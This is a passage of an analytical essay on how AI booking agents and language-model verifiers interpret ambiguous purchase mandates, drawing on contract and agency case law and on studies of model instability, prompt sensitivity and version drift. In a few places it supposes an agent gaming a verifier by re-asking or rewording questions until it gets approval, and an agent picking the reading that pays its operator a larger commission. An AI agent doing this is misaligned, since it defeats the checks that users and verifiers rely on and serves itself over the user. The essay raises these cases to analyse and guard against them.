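Courts usually avoid these difficulties by asking what a reasonable person would have understood the words to mean. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Rainy Sky SA v Kookmin Bank* (2011), this is how a court finds out what the parties to a contract meant by the language they used. The reasonable person is assumed to have the background knowledge that was reasonably available to both parties when they made the contract, so the court considers shared context but not private thoughts. In Kaplan's terms, the court supplies the context that turns a standing meaning into a content.

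The argument for this account is that other people can rely only on what they can observe. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (the chicken case), Friendly (1960) quoted Oliver Wendell Holmes's remark that a contract depends on the agreement of "two sets of external signs", not on whether the parties meant the same thing. Friendly then went through the signs one at a time.

The buyer's cables were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". The buyer said it had chosen the English word because it meant a young bird, whereas the German "Huhn" also covers stewing hens. It also called witnesses from the poultry trade. One testified that he would understand "chicken" as a broiler, but his evidence was weakened because he had taken care to write "broiler" in his own dealings when he wanted one. The contract's reference to government grading supported the seller,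 because the Department of Agriculture's regulations listed stewing chicken as a class of chicken. The price also supported the seller. The buyer had offered 33 cents a pound for the larger birds when young birds of that size cost 35 to 37 cents and the seller could get stewing hens for 30. The seller would have lost money by supplying young birds at that price, and the buyer could not have expected it to do so.

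Friendly found that the seller had honestly believed stewing hens would do. He added that this belief mattered only because it coincided with an objective meaning of the word, but he did not declare the broad sense correct. The burden of proof still decided the case after all this evidence, so a search for the reasonable reader's understanding can end without establishing a single meaning.

A reasonable reader of Ana's text would probably take the deadline to be Friday, because people who ask to be home by the weekend usually want to spend it at home. The courts in *Ruprecht* and *Wachsmuth* included the named day in the deadline, but those cases involved a single day, whereas a weekend lasts two. If Friday is right, the Saturday flight was also unauthorised, even though Ana would have been happy with it, but she could still accept it. A sensible person could also defend Sunday, so the bank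 would have to choose a reading.

A deeper problem is that the phrase "a reasonable reader" suggests a single person in a single position. Ana's agent may have read her earlier messages, whereas the airline has seen only a booking request. If an earlier message mentioned the lunch, a reasonable person in the agent's position would rule out Sunday, but one in the airline's position would not. The account needs to specify whose position counts, which may depend on whether Ana is in dispute with the airline or with the company that runs the agent.

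### Whatever a named reader says

The parties could instead agree beforehand on who will decide. Building contracts often let an engineer's certificate settle whether the work is complete, and sellers and buyers sometimes let a valuer fix a price. On the named-reader account, Ana's mandate works the same way. If she agrees that a particular model's answer settles what "by the weekend" allows, and that answer includes Sunday evening, she has to accept the flight. The parties get an answer for every case, quickly enough to use at checkout. Ana could also try some likely cases on the model before signing.

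*Frigaliment* contains a weaker version of this idea. The Swiss buyer had sent its first order by cable to a Mr. Stovicek, who showed it to Bauer, an officer of the selling company. Bauer testified that Stovicek told him the buyer wanted "any kind of chickens" and, when asked in German whether the cable meant "Huhn", said yes. The buyer objected that Stovicek had no authority to interpret its cable. Friendly accepted that Stovicek might have had no power to change the price or the delivery date, but reasoned that the buyer could not rely on the cable to show what the contract meant and also reject the explanation given by the man to whom it had sent the cable. By the same reasoning, if Ana's agent told the airline before paying that a Sunday return was acceptable, Ana would find it hard to disown that explanation in a dispute with the airline.

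Friendly, though, weighed Stovicek's answer with the other evidence, whereas the full named-reader account makes the reader's answer conclusive. If the model is the reader, it cannot be wrong about what "by the weekend" means. If it accepts the Tuesday flight, then Tuesday is by the weekend. If it gives different answers on two occasions, the same flight is both authorised and unauthorised. Ana's sentence no longer limits anything. Kripke raises a similar objection to the theory that a person means whatever rule fits the answers she is disposed to give. People are disposed to make mistakes in addition, and a theory of what they mean by "plus" has to allow us to call them mistakes.

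H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) suggests a repair. Hart compares a game in which the scorer's rulings are final with one in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses. In the first game, the scorer applies a scoring rule and can apply it wrongly, even if nobody may overturn the result. A named reader could have the same role. Its answer would end the dispute, but could still be better or worse than another answer. This version is much more plausible, but it needs one of the other accounts to define a better answer. The named reader also needs some independence, because if Ana names the agent that chose the flight, it will be judging its own booking.

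### Any reading within a reasonable range

The range account starts from the position of an agent who has to act on an unclear instruction and cannot wait for a court to find the best reading. If the words fairly allow two readings and the agent honestly acts on one, then on this account the principal has to accept the result, because she chose the words and gained from having someone else act on them. The agent has no authority to go outside the range of fair readings, so Ana has to accept the Sunday flight but not the one on Tuesday.

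The leading case is *Ireland v. Livingston* (1872). Livingston, a merchant in England, wrote to a firm in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar up to a maximum price. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if this helped the firm get a suitable vessel. The firm bought about 400 tons within his price and sent them in one ship. Livingston refused the cargo, arguing that he had ordered a single shipment of roughly 500 tons. The firm argued that his letter allowed it to send the sugar in parts. The Court of Queen's Bench found for the firm, the Exchequer Chamber for Livingston, and the House of Lords for the firm. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that a principal whose order has two possible meanings cannot disown an agent who acts in good faith on one of them, because the principal was at fault for not writing clearly. The disagreement among the judges supports this result, since it would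 be harsh to blame merchants in Mauritius for a reading that several English judges shared.

Courts have extended this protection to the other party to the deal. In the Ceylon case *Majeed v. Weiss et al* (1921), a London merchant telegraphed his agent, asking him to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was also meant to accept the renewed offer, and did so. The court held the merchant to the contract and stated that the seller, as well as the agent, could insist on it. The airline is in the seller's position in Ana's case. The High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906) applied *Ireland v. Livingston* to a document that could reasonably be read as allowing agents to make provisional contracts, which would stand unless their principals objected. If the other party had relied on that reading and the principals failed to object within a reasonable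 time, a jury could infer that the principals had agreed. Ana would be in a weaker position if she received the Sunday booking and waited three weeks to complain.

Section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) leads to similar results through a more careful test. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent's interpretation must be one that a reasonable person in its position would reach given the context, including what the agent has notice of and its duty of loyalty to the principal. This test resembles the reasonable-reader account, but the agent's understanding matters as well as the text. Two careful agents could reach different conclusions about "by the weekend" and both be reasonable. The Restatement's definition of actual authority has the same feature, since it depends on what the agent "reasonably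 believes" the principal wishes, and that belief can be false.

The section also covers some gaps in an instruction, because authority extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. In Open Casebook's example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country may buy petrol for the trip but not a gaming system. Paying an airport tax on Ana's ticket would be like buying the petrol. A checked bag is harder to classify, since some people need one for a conference and others do not.

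*Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes a principal's consent as an advance expression of her will, which can oblige her later even if she would then rather be free of it. DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, also says that the agent must interpret instructions according to what it reasonably understands the principal would want when it acts, and that the principal can send further instructions in the meantime. These points are compatible. If Ana changes her mind and tells nobody, her earlier consent stands. But if she writes to the agent on Tuesday about the family lunch, it can no longer treat Sunday as acceptable, even though the signed text hasn't changed. An airline that sees only the signed text would not know about her message, so it may be entitled to rely on the booking even when the agent should not have made it.

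All this comes from law about human agents. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between two persons, and a program is not a person in this sense. The rules could apply to the company that runs Ana's agent, but a court may find that the company is not her agent either. DeMott discusses *Johnson v. Priceline.com*, in which customers bid for hotel rooms. Priceline accepted a bid only if it could get the room for less, and kept the difference without telling the customer. The customers claimed that Priceline had acted as their travel agent and breached its duty to them. A US appeals court upheld the dismissal of the claim in 2013 because they had not adequately alleged an agency relationship. If the company that runs Ana's agent won the same argument, she would have to rely on her contract with it and on consumer law.

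The main objection to the range account is that it rewards an agent for choosing whichever fair reading suits the agent. Suppose the company earns a larger commission on the Sunday flight. "By the weekend" can mean "no later than Sunday", so on the simplest version of the account Ana has to accept the flight. The duty of loyalty in section 2.02 prevents this result, at least where the company is legally her agent. Her ambiguous phrase also doesn't count as consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal, because according to DeMott such consent must concern a specific act or type of act and follow disclosure of the relevant facts.

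An honest agent may also have a duty to ask. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the English Court of Appeal said that someone who relies on his own interpretation of unclear instructions must have acted reasonably, and that it may be right to seek clarification first if the ambiguity is obvious and time permits. The firm in Mauritius would have waited weeks for a reply by ship, but Ana's agent could message her and might have an answer within minutes. Even without asking, it could have booked the Friday flight, which satisfies both senses of "by". Booking the Sunday flight may therefore have been unreasonable even if it fits a fair reading of the words, particularly if it saved her only 20 dollars.

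The table shows how the simplest version of each account treats the four flights, assuming that a reasonable reader would settle on Friday.

| Account | Friday evening | Saturday morning | Sunday evening | Next Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| Intention | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| Reasonable reader | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Named reader | as the reader decides | as the reader decides | as the reader decides | as the reader decides |
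| Range | accept | accept | accept | reject |

For Ana's dispute with the company, the rule in section 2.02 seems better than any row of the table. It follows her intention if the agent knew it, and otherwise protects the agent only if its understanding was reasonable for someone with a duty to serve her. Against the airline, the range account is more defensible, because the airline did not know about the lunch and had no duty to find out. Ana might therefore have to pay for the Sunday flight and still have a claim against the company.

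### When the signer did not choose the words

Lord Chelmsford placed the risk on the principal because the principal had written an unclear order. That reason applies to Ana if she typed "get me back by the weekend" herself. But an agent can also draft the purpose text from a conversation, or a platform can offer a template, and the user may do little more than press a button. In that case, she has signed an unclear phrase that someone else wrote.

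Contract law has a rule for this, often called *contra proferentem*. If a term has more than one reasonable meaning, the court prefers the one less favourable to the party who supplied the words. Section 206 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts states the rule for US law. Under the European Union's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, the interpretation most favourable to the consumer prevails when the meaning of a written term is in doubt. So if the company's software wrote "by the weekend" and Ana only approved it, the company should not benefit from the wider sense. Between the company and Ana, the phrase would require her to return before the weekend, or at least would not cover a Sunday evening flight.

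The rule applies only between reasonable meanings, so Ana could not use it to claim that the phrase meant Wednesday. It differs in kind from the tests in *Rainy Sky*. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), the US Supreme Court described it as a last resort that applies only after a court has failed to discover what the parties intended. The rule then allocates the loss on grounds of policy. The burden of proof in *Frigaliment* similarly decided a case that the meaning of the word had left open, but that burden usually falls on whoever sues, while *contra proferentem* depends on who wrote the term. If Ana sued over wording that the company had drafted, the burden of proof could favor the company while *contra proferentem* favored Ana.

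A sensible division would still let the airline keep the fare and require the company to compensate Ana. The airline didn't write the text, and from its point of view the words came from Ana's side.

Cases are harder when both parties contributed to the wording. Ana might type "home for the weekend, please", which the agent shortens to "return by weekend" before asking her to sign. She could have corrected the change, but the company introduced it and was better placed to notice that "by" has two senses. If its software writes such sentences every day, the company can learn which phrases cause trouble, while Ana may sign only a few mandates a year.

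Some areas of commerce make the signer responsible for being careful. Bank customers who arranged documentary credits (letters of credit) under the industry's 1993 rules had to give "complete and precise" instructions. Those customers are mostly businesses that deal with banks regularly, but even they don't always succeed. *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits*, a legal commentary on a dispute between two banks under these rules, observes that some ambiguity is inevitable in practice. It would be unreasonable to expect more precision from someone booking a flight on her phone.

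Placing every loss on the company would also have drawbacks. Its agent would have an incentive to ask Ana about each doubtful word, and she would end up supervising the task she had tried to delegate. A better rule would place the loss on whoever could more easily have prevented the misunderstanding. Ana would bear the risk of a phrase she wrote herself, if the agent's reading was fair and it had no good reason to think she meant something else. The company would bear the risk of phrases its software introduced, and of any ambiguity its agent noticed, or should have noticed, while Ana was still available to answer a question.

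## How far readers of the same text disagree

The rules for dividing the loss between Ana and the company matter only if readers differ over phrases like "by the weekend". If nearly everyone understood the phrase the same way, it would have only one fair reading, and it would hardly matter which model a mandate named as its reader. Researchers have measured how much readers differ, mostly with contracts, insurance policies and court cases. Their results depend a good deal on whether they compare people, different models, repeated runs of one model, or different wordings of the same question.

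### People

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took three real contracts and hid one clause in each. For each contract, they described a dispute that the hidden clause would have settled and asked readers to pick one of four outcomes. In the first dispute, a music agency claimed its commission for a concert that the artist had cancelled after a fall. In the second, a client settled his injury claim without telling his lawyers, who still wanted their fee. In the third, a tea company refused to pay for extra bottles that a manufacturer had made because the company forecast that it would need them. The study tests how people fill gaps in a text, which is similar to deciding whether Ana's 400 dollars has to cover a checked bag. Unlike Ana's bank, the researchers had the missing clause, so they knew the right answer.

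The 465 members of the public chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The 48 lawyers and judges, who had a median of 18.5 years in practice, were right 59% of the time. Results varied a lot between contracts. For example, 32.2% of the public were right about the concert and 71.1% about the lawyers' fee. The legal professionals did better than the public on both, but worse on the bottles.

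These accuracy figures also imply a minimum level of disagreement. If a share *p* of readers answers correctly, a random pair contains one right and one wrong reader with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and those two must disagree. This is about 44% of pairs for the concert and 41% for the fee. The true rates are probably higher, because two readers who are both wrong can also disagree.

More training doesn't remove disagreement on points the text doesn't cover. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners trained by Thailand's Bar Council graded the same 15 exam answers. They agreed where the marking regulation prescribed how to grade. The regulation did not say how to treat an answer that lacked the decisive citation, and the examiners split two to one over whether the citation was a detail within a grade band or determined the band. Three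 examiners are too few to estimate how common such splits are, but both readings were coherent, so the split is hard to attribute to carelessness.

People also tend to overestimate how many others share their reading of a text. Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson called this a "false consensus bias" in a 2008 article on contract interpretation. The bias may explain why someone like Ana would sign "by the weekend" without suspecting the phrase needed a date.

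### Models compared with people and with each other

A company might hope to replace the reasonable reader with a language model that answers as most people would. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) gives this idea some support. It compared people's and models' answers to 25 legal questions about what is reasonable, and the models' answers tended to follow the human ones. For each question, it measured the probability that a randomly chosen model answer is higher than a randomly chosen human answer, which is 0.5 if neither group tends to answer higher. The two groups differed significantly on 19 questions, but the probability was at least 0.80 or at most 0.20 on only four. It reached 0.94 on a question about detaining immigrants. The models also leaned more towards governments and corporations than people did, which would concern a customer in a dispute with a company.

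The models' answers were also more alike than the human ones, even on questions where the typical model answer fell within the human range. The Thai study found something similar when 26 models graded the same exam answers. On the contested points, 22 of them scored in or near the range of the two examiners in the majority. Only GPT-5.4 Nano approached the minority reading, and its scores were not consistently within that range. Choosing the model that agrees best with a human panel will therefore tend to select the majority's reading. If two thirds of careful readers thought a Sunday return was fine and a third did not, a group of models might accept it almost unanimously, which would hide the disagreement.

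Agreement looks weaker in individual cases. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 138 short scenarios about insurance claims. Each contained a definition from a policy, an account of a loss, and the question of whether an ordinary English speaker would think the policy covers it. More than 1,300 native speakers in the United States had answered the same questions in an earlier survey, about 30 for each scenario. The researchers checked how well a model's probability of answering "covered" predicted the share of people who gave that answer.

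GPT-4 did best. With the most favourable wording of the question, its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in the human answers (*R*² = 0.60). When the researchers used the human data to choose the best cut-off between "covered" and "not covered", GPT-4 matched the human majority in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one scenario where GPT-4 didn't match, a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her policy covered "a sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source". Only 17% of people thought she was covered, but GPT-4 gave coverage a high probability.

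The models also differed greatly from one another. On the simplest wording, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered "not covered" in all 138 scenarios, while two Llama models with 1 billion parameters answered "covered" in all of them. The human majority said "covered" in 84. If a contract had named one of those small models as its reader, the choice of model would have decided every claim, regardless of the details of the loss.

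Nobody is likely to choose such small models for this purpose, and larger ones agree more. Arbel and Hoffman also tested six recent models on 119 commercial contracts, most of them filed in 2026, with one clause hidden in each. The models chose the right outcome 87% of the time overall, with individual scores between 84% and 92%. All six were right on 87 contracts. They also tended to make mistakes on the same contracts. All six missed the same five, and chose the same wrong answer on two of those. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Agreement among six models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among six independent readers, which matters for any scheme that requires several models to approve a purchase.

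### One model asked the same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, measured how often a model gives different answers to the same question. They took 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, and had OpenAI's o1 model condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. The model also changed the names, since other models had probably seen the original decisions in training. They then asked three models which party should win, sending each identical question 20 times with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible.

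The researchers called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. This is a strict standard, because one differing answer is enough, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 gave nearly unanimous answers to many of their unstable questions. The o1 model, which can't be set to minimise randomness, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions they gave it. All these models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about the models an agent would use now.

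A legal expert read pairs of answers in which one model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question. The expert found none of the analyses unsound, because the model had only weighed the arguments differently. One case depended on whether a restriction on commercial speech was no more extensive than necessary, and the models judged that standard met in some runs and not in others. "Cheap" leaves a similar judgement to the reader, so a model could accept a 290-dollar fare in one run and reject it in another.

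Suppose a model accepts that fare in 14 runs out of 20. If Ana's agent and the merchant each ask the model once, the chance that they get different answers is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, even though both use the same model and signed text. An agent can also exploit this variation by asking repeatedly until the model accepts. If a model rejects a Sunday flight 70% of the time, an agent that can ask five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one acceptance, provided the runs are independent. A verifier that relied on a single stored "yes" would need to know how many times the agent had asked.

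There was little sign that the same questions were difficult for every model. All three models were unstable on 24 of the 500 questions, a small share, though about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated. Most of the instability was specific to one model, so a phrase that gives steady results with one may not do so with another. This makes it harder for a company to list the phrases to avoid.

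### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, scoring every possible next token at each step. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, so the same input should produce the same output. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used temperature 0 for their three main models and still got different answers from the same input.

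Computers round these scores to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1000, it rounds 1004 to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

This does not explain why the order varies when the input is the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) argues that the main cause is batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. Ana's agent cannot control or see how many other people are using the service, so the same question can go through slightly different arithmetic in the morning and in the evening. Another common explanation is that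 the chip's many processors finish at slightly different times, so their results arrive in a different order on each run. The paper argues that this is not the main cause, because the calculations in a typical model do not depend on which processor finishes first.

The resulting differences are tiny, and they affect which token is chosen only when two tokens have almost equal scores. But one different token can change the rest of the text, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. In the laboratory's experiment, Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

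The laboratory then changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the sums, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model, a set of requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the fix. Whoever runs a model can remove this source of variation if they accept slower responses, although a change of chip or software could still alter the results.

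Batching is a less certain cause of the reversals in the legal experiment. Those models ran on their owners' servers, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme could only list possible causes, including the order in which numbers were added and differences in hardware. The difference between the Feynman texts was harmless because both birthplaces are correct, but when a legal question has balanced arguments, a small change early in the reasoning can reverse the verdict.

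Repeatable software would help an adjudicator check what a verifier's model answered in May, because the same model, software, hardware and complete input should produce the same answer. The agent would also gain nothing by asking an identical question five times, though it could still try a different question.

### The same question in different words

Ana's signature fixes her purpose text but not the question someone asks a model about it. A merchant might send the model "Does this flight comply with the instruction?" while the company's software sends "Does this flight violate the instruction?" The two questions should get opposite answers.

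Some judges have already asked models questions of this kind. Kevin Newsom, a US appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a 2024 case about whether a contractor's insurance covered installing a trampoline. He reasoned that models may be able to predict how people use words because they learn from so much everyday writing. Purushothama and colleagues wanted to test this reasoning, so they used mostly models with little training beyond reading text and following instructions.

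One study asked 15 language models about 138 insurance claims, wording the question nine ways for each claim. One version was "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?" Others put "no" before "yes", asked whether John was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered the two answers as options A and B. The facts and the policy stayed the same. A model's answers agreed across all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. GPT-4 was fully consistent on 5 claims and gave the same answer to at least eight wordings on 68, about half of the 138.

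Some of these questions are hard for people too, such as whether one disagrees with the statement that John is not covered. But even when the researchers left out the four wordings that caused the most trouble, the answers were unanimous in only 33% of cases. Asking a 70-billion-parameter Llama model whether it agreed that the person was *not* covered, rather than whether it agreed that the person *was* covered, moved the share of answers in favour of coverage by 46 percentage points. *Not ready for the bench*, an earlier paper by the same team, also found that subtle prompt changes affected the models' judgements.

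Newer models appear to handle changes of wording better. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and two members of the original team collected new human answers to similar insurance questions and tested GPT-5. In its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before answering, GPT-5 was fairly robust to rewording. Its answers still did not correlate well with human judgements. This partly weakens the case against using models as readers. A company could worry less about the exact phrasing of its question, but it could not assume that its customers would agree with the model's answer, even if that answer was consistent.

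Arbel and Hoffman ran a simpler check with recent models. For each of 145 agreements, they asked a model in one session whether party A should win and in another whether party B should. The answers were consistent about 85% of the time. In the rest, the model in effect told both parties they should win, or that neither should. If Ana's bank asked whether she should get her money back and the airline asked whether it could keep the fare, a model could similarly answer yes to both.

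Purushothama and colleagues warn about "prompt shopping", in which someone with an interest in the outcome rewords a question until the model gives the answer they want. An agent could do this automatically before each purchase. A verifier can prevent this by using a single wording chosen before anyone knows which flight is in dispute, although that wording may consistently favour one side.

### A reader can be stable and wrong

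A consistent reader may be consistently wrong. The small Llama models that answered "covered" to every claim were perfectly predictable but useless as interpreters. The court cases show that stability and accuracy can be only loosely related. The table compares each model's instability with how often it chose the party that had won in court.

| Model | Questions with unstable answers | Agreement with the court |
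|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude 3.5 was a quarter as likely as GPT-4o to be unstable on a question, but it agreed with the courts no more often. The courts' decisions are an imperfect standard, since a judge had dissented in every case and the models saw only a summary. Pairs of models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, so they shared a tendency that the courts did not. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have favoured one side, or that similar training may have led the models to similar conclusions.

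Arbel and Hoffman's bottle contract is a clearer example because the hidden clause contains the right answer. In 84 runs, the models correctly said that the tea company had to pay for the extra bottles, and were then asked at what price. Under the clause, the manufacturer could choose between the current market price and the cost of materials plus storage. The models got this wrong in all 84 runs, and in 81 they chose the same wrong option, the price listed in the contract. The researchers think the models gave too much weight to the price list in the first section. People did much better. An adjudicator who tested the models by asking again would have seen almost complete agreement on the mistake.

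A further experiment indicates where such errors come from. With the three original contracts, the models recovered the hidden term 88% of the time. When the researchers gave them only the contract's title and the dispute, they still scored 68% by relying on what such contracts usually contain. For the concert contract, which was less typical, their accuracy without the text fell almost to chance. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about deals and one third from the particular contract's wording.

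General expectations help as long as the parties wanted the usual thing. In the set of 119 contracts, the models were right 93.6% of the time when the hidden clause followed normal practice or the legal default, but only 59.8% of the time when it didn't. These figures are approximate because a model classified the clauses as normal or unusual. They suggest that a principal with ordinary wishes can leave more out of a mandate. If Ana wants to reach Lisbon two days early to see a friend, a model that fills the gap with what conference travellers usually want may book her for the evening before. It might do so every time, and several other models might make the same booking.

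### One answer where several are open

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, discuss a different problem, which can arise even if a model's answer is one a sensible person could give. In their definition, ambiguity collapse happens when a model meets a term with several legitimate interpretations and settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally discuss, dispute and justify meanings. The definition covers vague terms as well as ambiguous ones, so both "cheap" and "by the weekend" could qualify. It leaves out words with one clearly correct sense in context, such as "flight" in "direct flight".

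The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. One of its examples is an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT to decide which library books contained "sex acts" under a state law. People also settle the meaning of unclear terms, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues see three differences when a model does it. A model can apply its choice to a very large number of cases, users tend to treat its answer as final, and it usually lacks the procedures that let people trace and appeal an institution's decision. They also distinguish between two things a single answer can hide, that other interpretations are reasonable and that a case is borderline.

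The paper acknowledges that giving a single answer is not always harmful, since a model often has to choose an interpretation to be useful. Ana's agent must eventually book a flight. The harm comes if it reports "Sunday complies" when it could have reported that Sunday complies on one sense of "by" and fails on the other, because everyone who acts later may then take the question as settled. With the fuller report, the agent could choose the Friday flight or ask Ana, and a verifier would know that the approval depended on a disputed reading.

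Most of the experiments on legal texts required models to choose an answer, so they cannot show how often models would say that a text supports both answers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked which of two parties should win. Purushothama and colleagues asked the models for a yes or a no, although people in the earlier survey could also answer "can't decide". Some of the instability in these studies may therefore come from questions that a model would have called unclear if allowed. If so, the verifier's software should accept "unclear" as a result. A model that gave this answer too often would send Ana too many questions, so someone would also have to test how well it recognises doubtful cases.

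### How far the results apply to errands

Most of this evidence comes from texts that people were already disputing or that researchers chose because they were difficult. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately used cases that had divided the judges. Their questions also required a model to weigh facts, statutes and competing interests, a bigger task than deciding what one phrase means. An instruction to book a flight to Lisbon contains mostly words that no competent reader would dispute. The 43% figure therefore doesn't show that a model would interpret nearly half of all mandates inconsistently.

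Mandates may be harder to interpret because they give readers less context. Arbel and Hoffman's readers could infer the missing clause from the rest of the contract, which sometimes contained strong hints. The concert contract, for example, stated elsewhere that a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Ana's purpose text is one sentence long, so a reader who wonders about checked bags has little else to go on. The hidden clauses were also terms the parties had agreed and written down, whereas Ana may never have thought about luggage, in which case there is no hidden answer to recover.

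People also disagree about everyday language, as YouGov's survey about "this weekend" and "next weekend" showed. Most mandates may never cause a dispute, but the ones that reach a bank or a court will tend to be those in which a doubtful word made a difference. The results from contested texts are a better guide to these disputed mandates than to mandates in general.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues used requests to agents, but each requirement had one correct value, so it measured errors rather than disagreement over wording that allows several readings. A travel company could measure that disagreement by showing Ana's sentence and the four return flights to a few hundred customers. It could also give the same material to its models, in several wordings and over many runs, and count how often each group accepted each flight. If nearly all the customers accepted the Friday flight and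 about half accepted the Sunday one, the company would know to have its agent ask about Sunday before Ana signs.

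## How model version and context change the reading

A test of which flights customers and models accept describes those models only as they were on the day of the test. Ana's mandate runs for 30 days, and the agent may spend most of them waiting for fares to fall. Her signature fixes the text t in R(t, r, c) for all 30 days, but the reader r and the context c can change.

Suppose Ana signs an instruction on Monday 12 April (day 1) about a conference that runs from Wednesday 12 to Friday 14 May. In the chat before signing, she tells the agent the conference's name and dates and asks it to check with her before buying a non-refundable ticket. The agent books on Monday 10 May (day 29). The signature check succeeds on both days, but any of the following could have changed in between.

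| What changes | Day 1 | Day 29 | Words affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | the old version accepts fares up to about 290 dollars | the new version stops at about 240 dollars | "cheap" |
| System prompt | "find the lowest fare" | "find the best value, including baggage" | "cheap" |
| Conversation | the agent has the whole chat | it has a summary without the conference dates | "the conference", "by the weekend" |
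| Date | the coming weekend is 17–18 April | the coming weekend is 15–16 May | "the weekend" |
| Offers | direct return fares run from 210 to 395 dollars | they run from 340 to 520 dollars | "cheap" |
| Who reads | the agent that had the chat with Ana | a booking program that has only the signed text | all of them |

### A new version of the model

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. One test asked whether a number was prime and told the model to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The March version of GPT-4 wrote out its steps, averaging 638 characters per answer. The June version answered in about four characters and nearly always said the number was composite, which was right about half the time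 because half the numbers were prime. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 had become worse at arithmetic. The request to think step by step added 24 percentage points to its accuracy in March but almost nothing in June, because the later version no longer acted on it.

Those models are long obsolete, and whether a number is prime has a correct answer, unlike whether a fare is cheap. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested recent models on a question of judgement, whether a research paper is good enough for a conference. Twenty models reviewed the same 24 submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine-learning conference, with the same instructions. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the papers on the accepting side of the scale. Opus 5.5, released in September, did so for 12%. The figure for the human reviews was 31%. On another 183 papers drawn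 at random, the gap between the two versions was 52 percentage points. When Guo reran both versions on the original papers, only one paper changed sides, so chance variation between runs cannot explain the gap.

The two versions ranked papers similarly and differed mainly in their threshold for acceptance. On 57 further papers, their rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but the shares they would accept differed by 44 percentage points. Two versions of Ana's agent could likewise rank 210 dollars as better than 290, and 290 as better than 395, yet differ on whether 290 is cheap.

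The change came partly from the later version finding more weaknesses. Its critiques listed a median of 27 per paper, compared with 12 for the earlier version. Another model checked a sample of these against the papers and found that the text supported more than 80% of them for both versions. A newer model might be stricter with Ana's mandate for the same reason. It might detect that she could have wanted the flight home to be direct too, and reject a connecting return flight that the old version would have bought.

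Newer versions are not always stricter, though. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how neighbouring versions of three models scored research proposals. Qwen became about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient, and Gemma may have become slightly stricter. The new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a specific justification for each. In the essay-scoring tests in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), all five version changes shifted severity, but in no consistent direction.

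The right fix depends on what changed. If the model became stricter about every fare by the same amount, the company can move its threshold. If the new version also factors in baggage fees, it may separate two fares that the old version treated alike, and adjusting the old scores can't reproduce that difference. If the new version gives nearly every fare the same score, the company should stop using it for this purpose.

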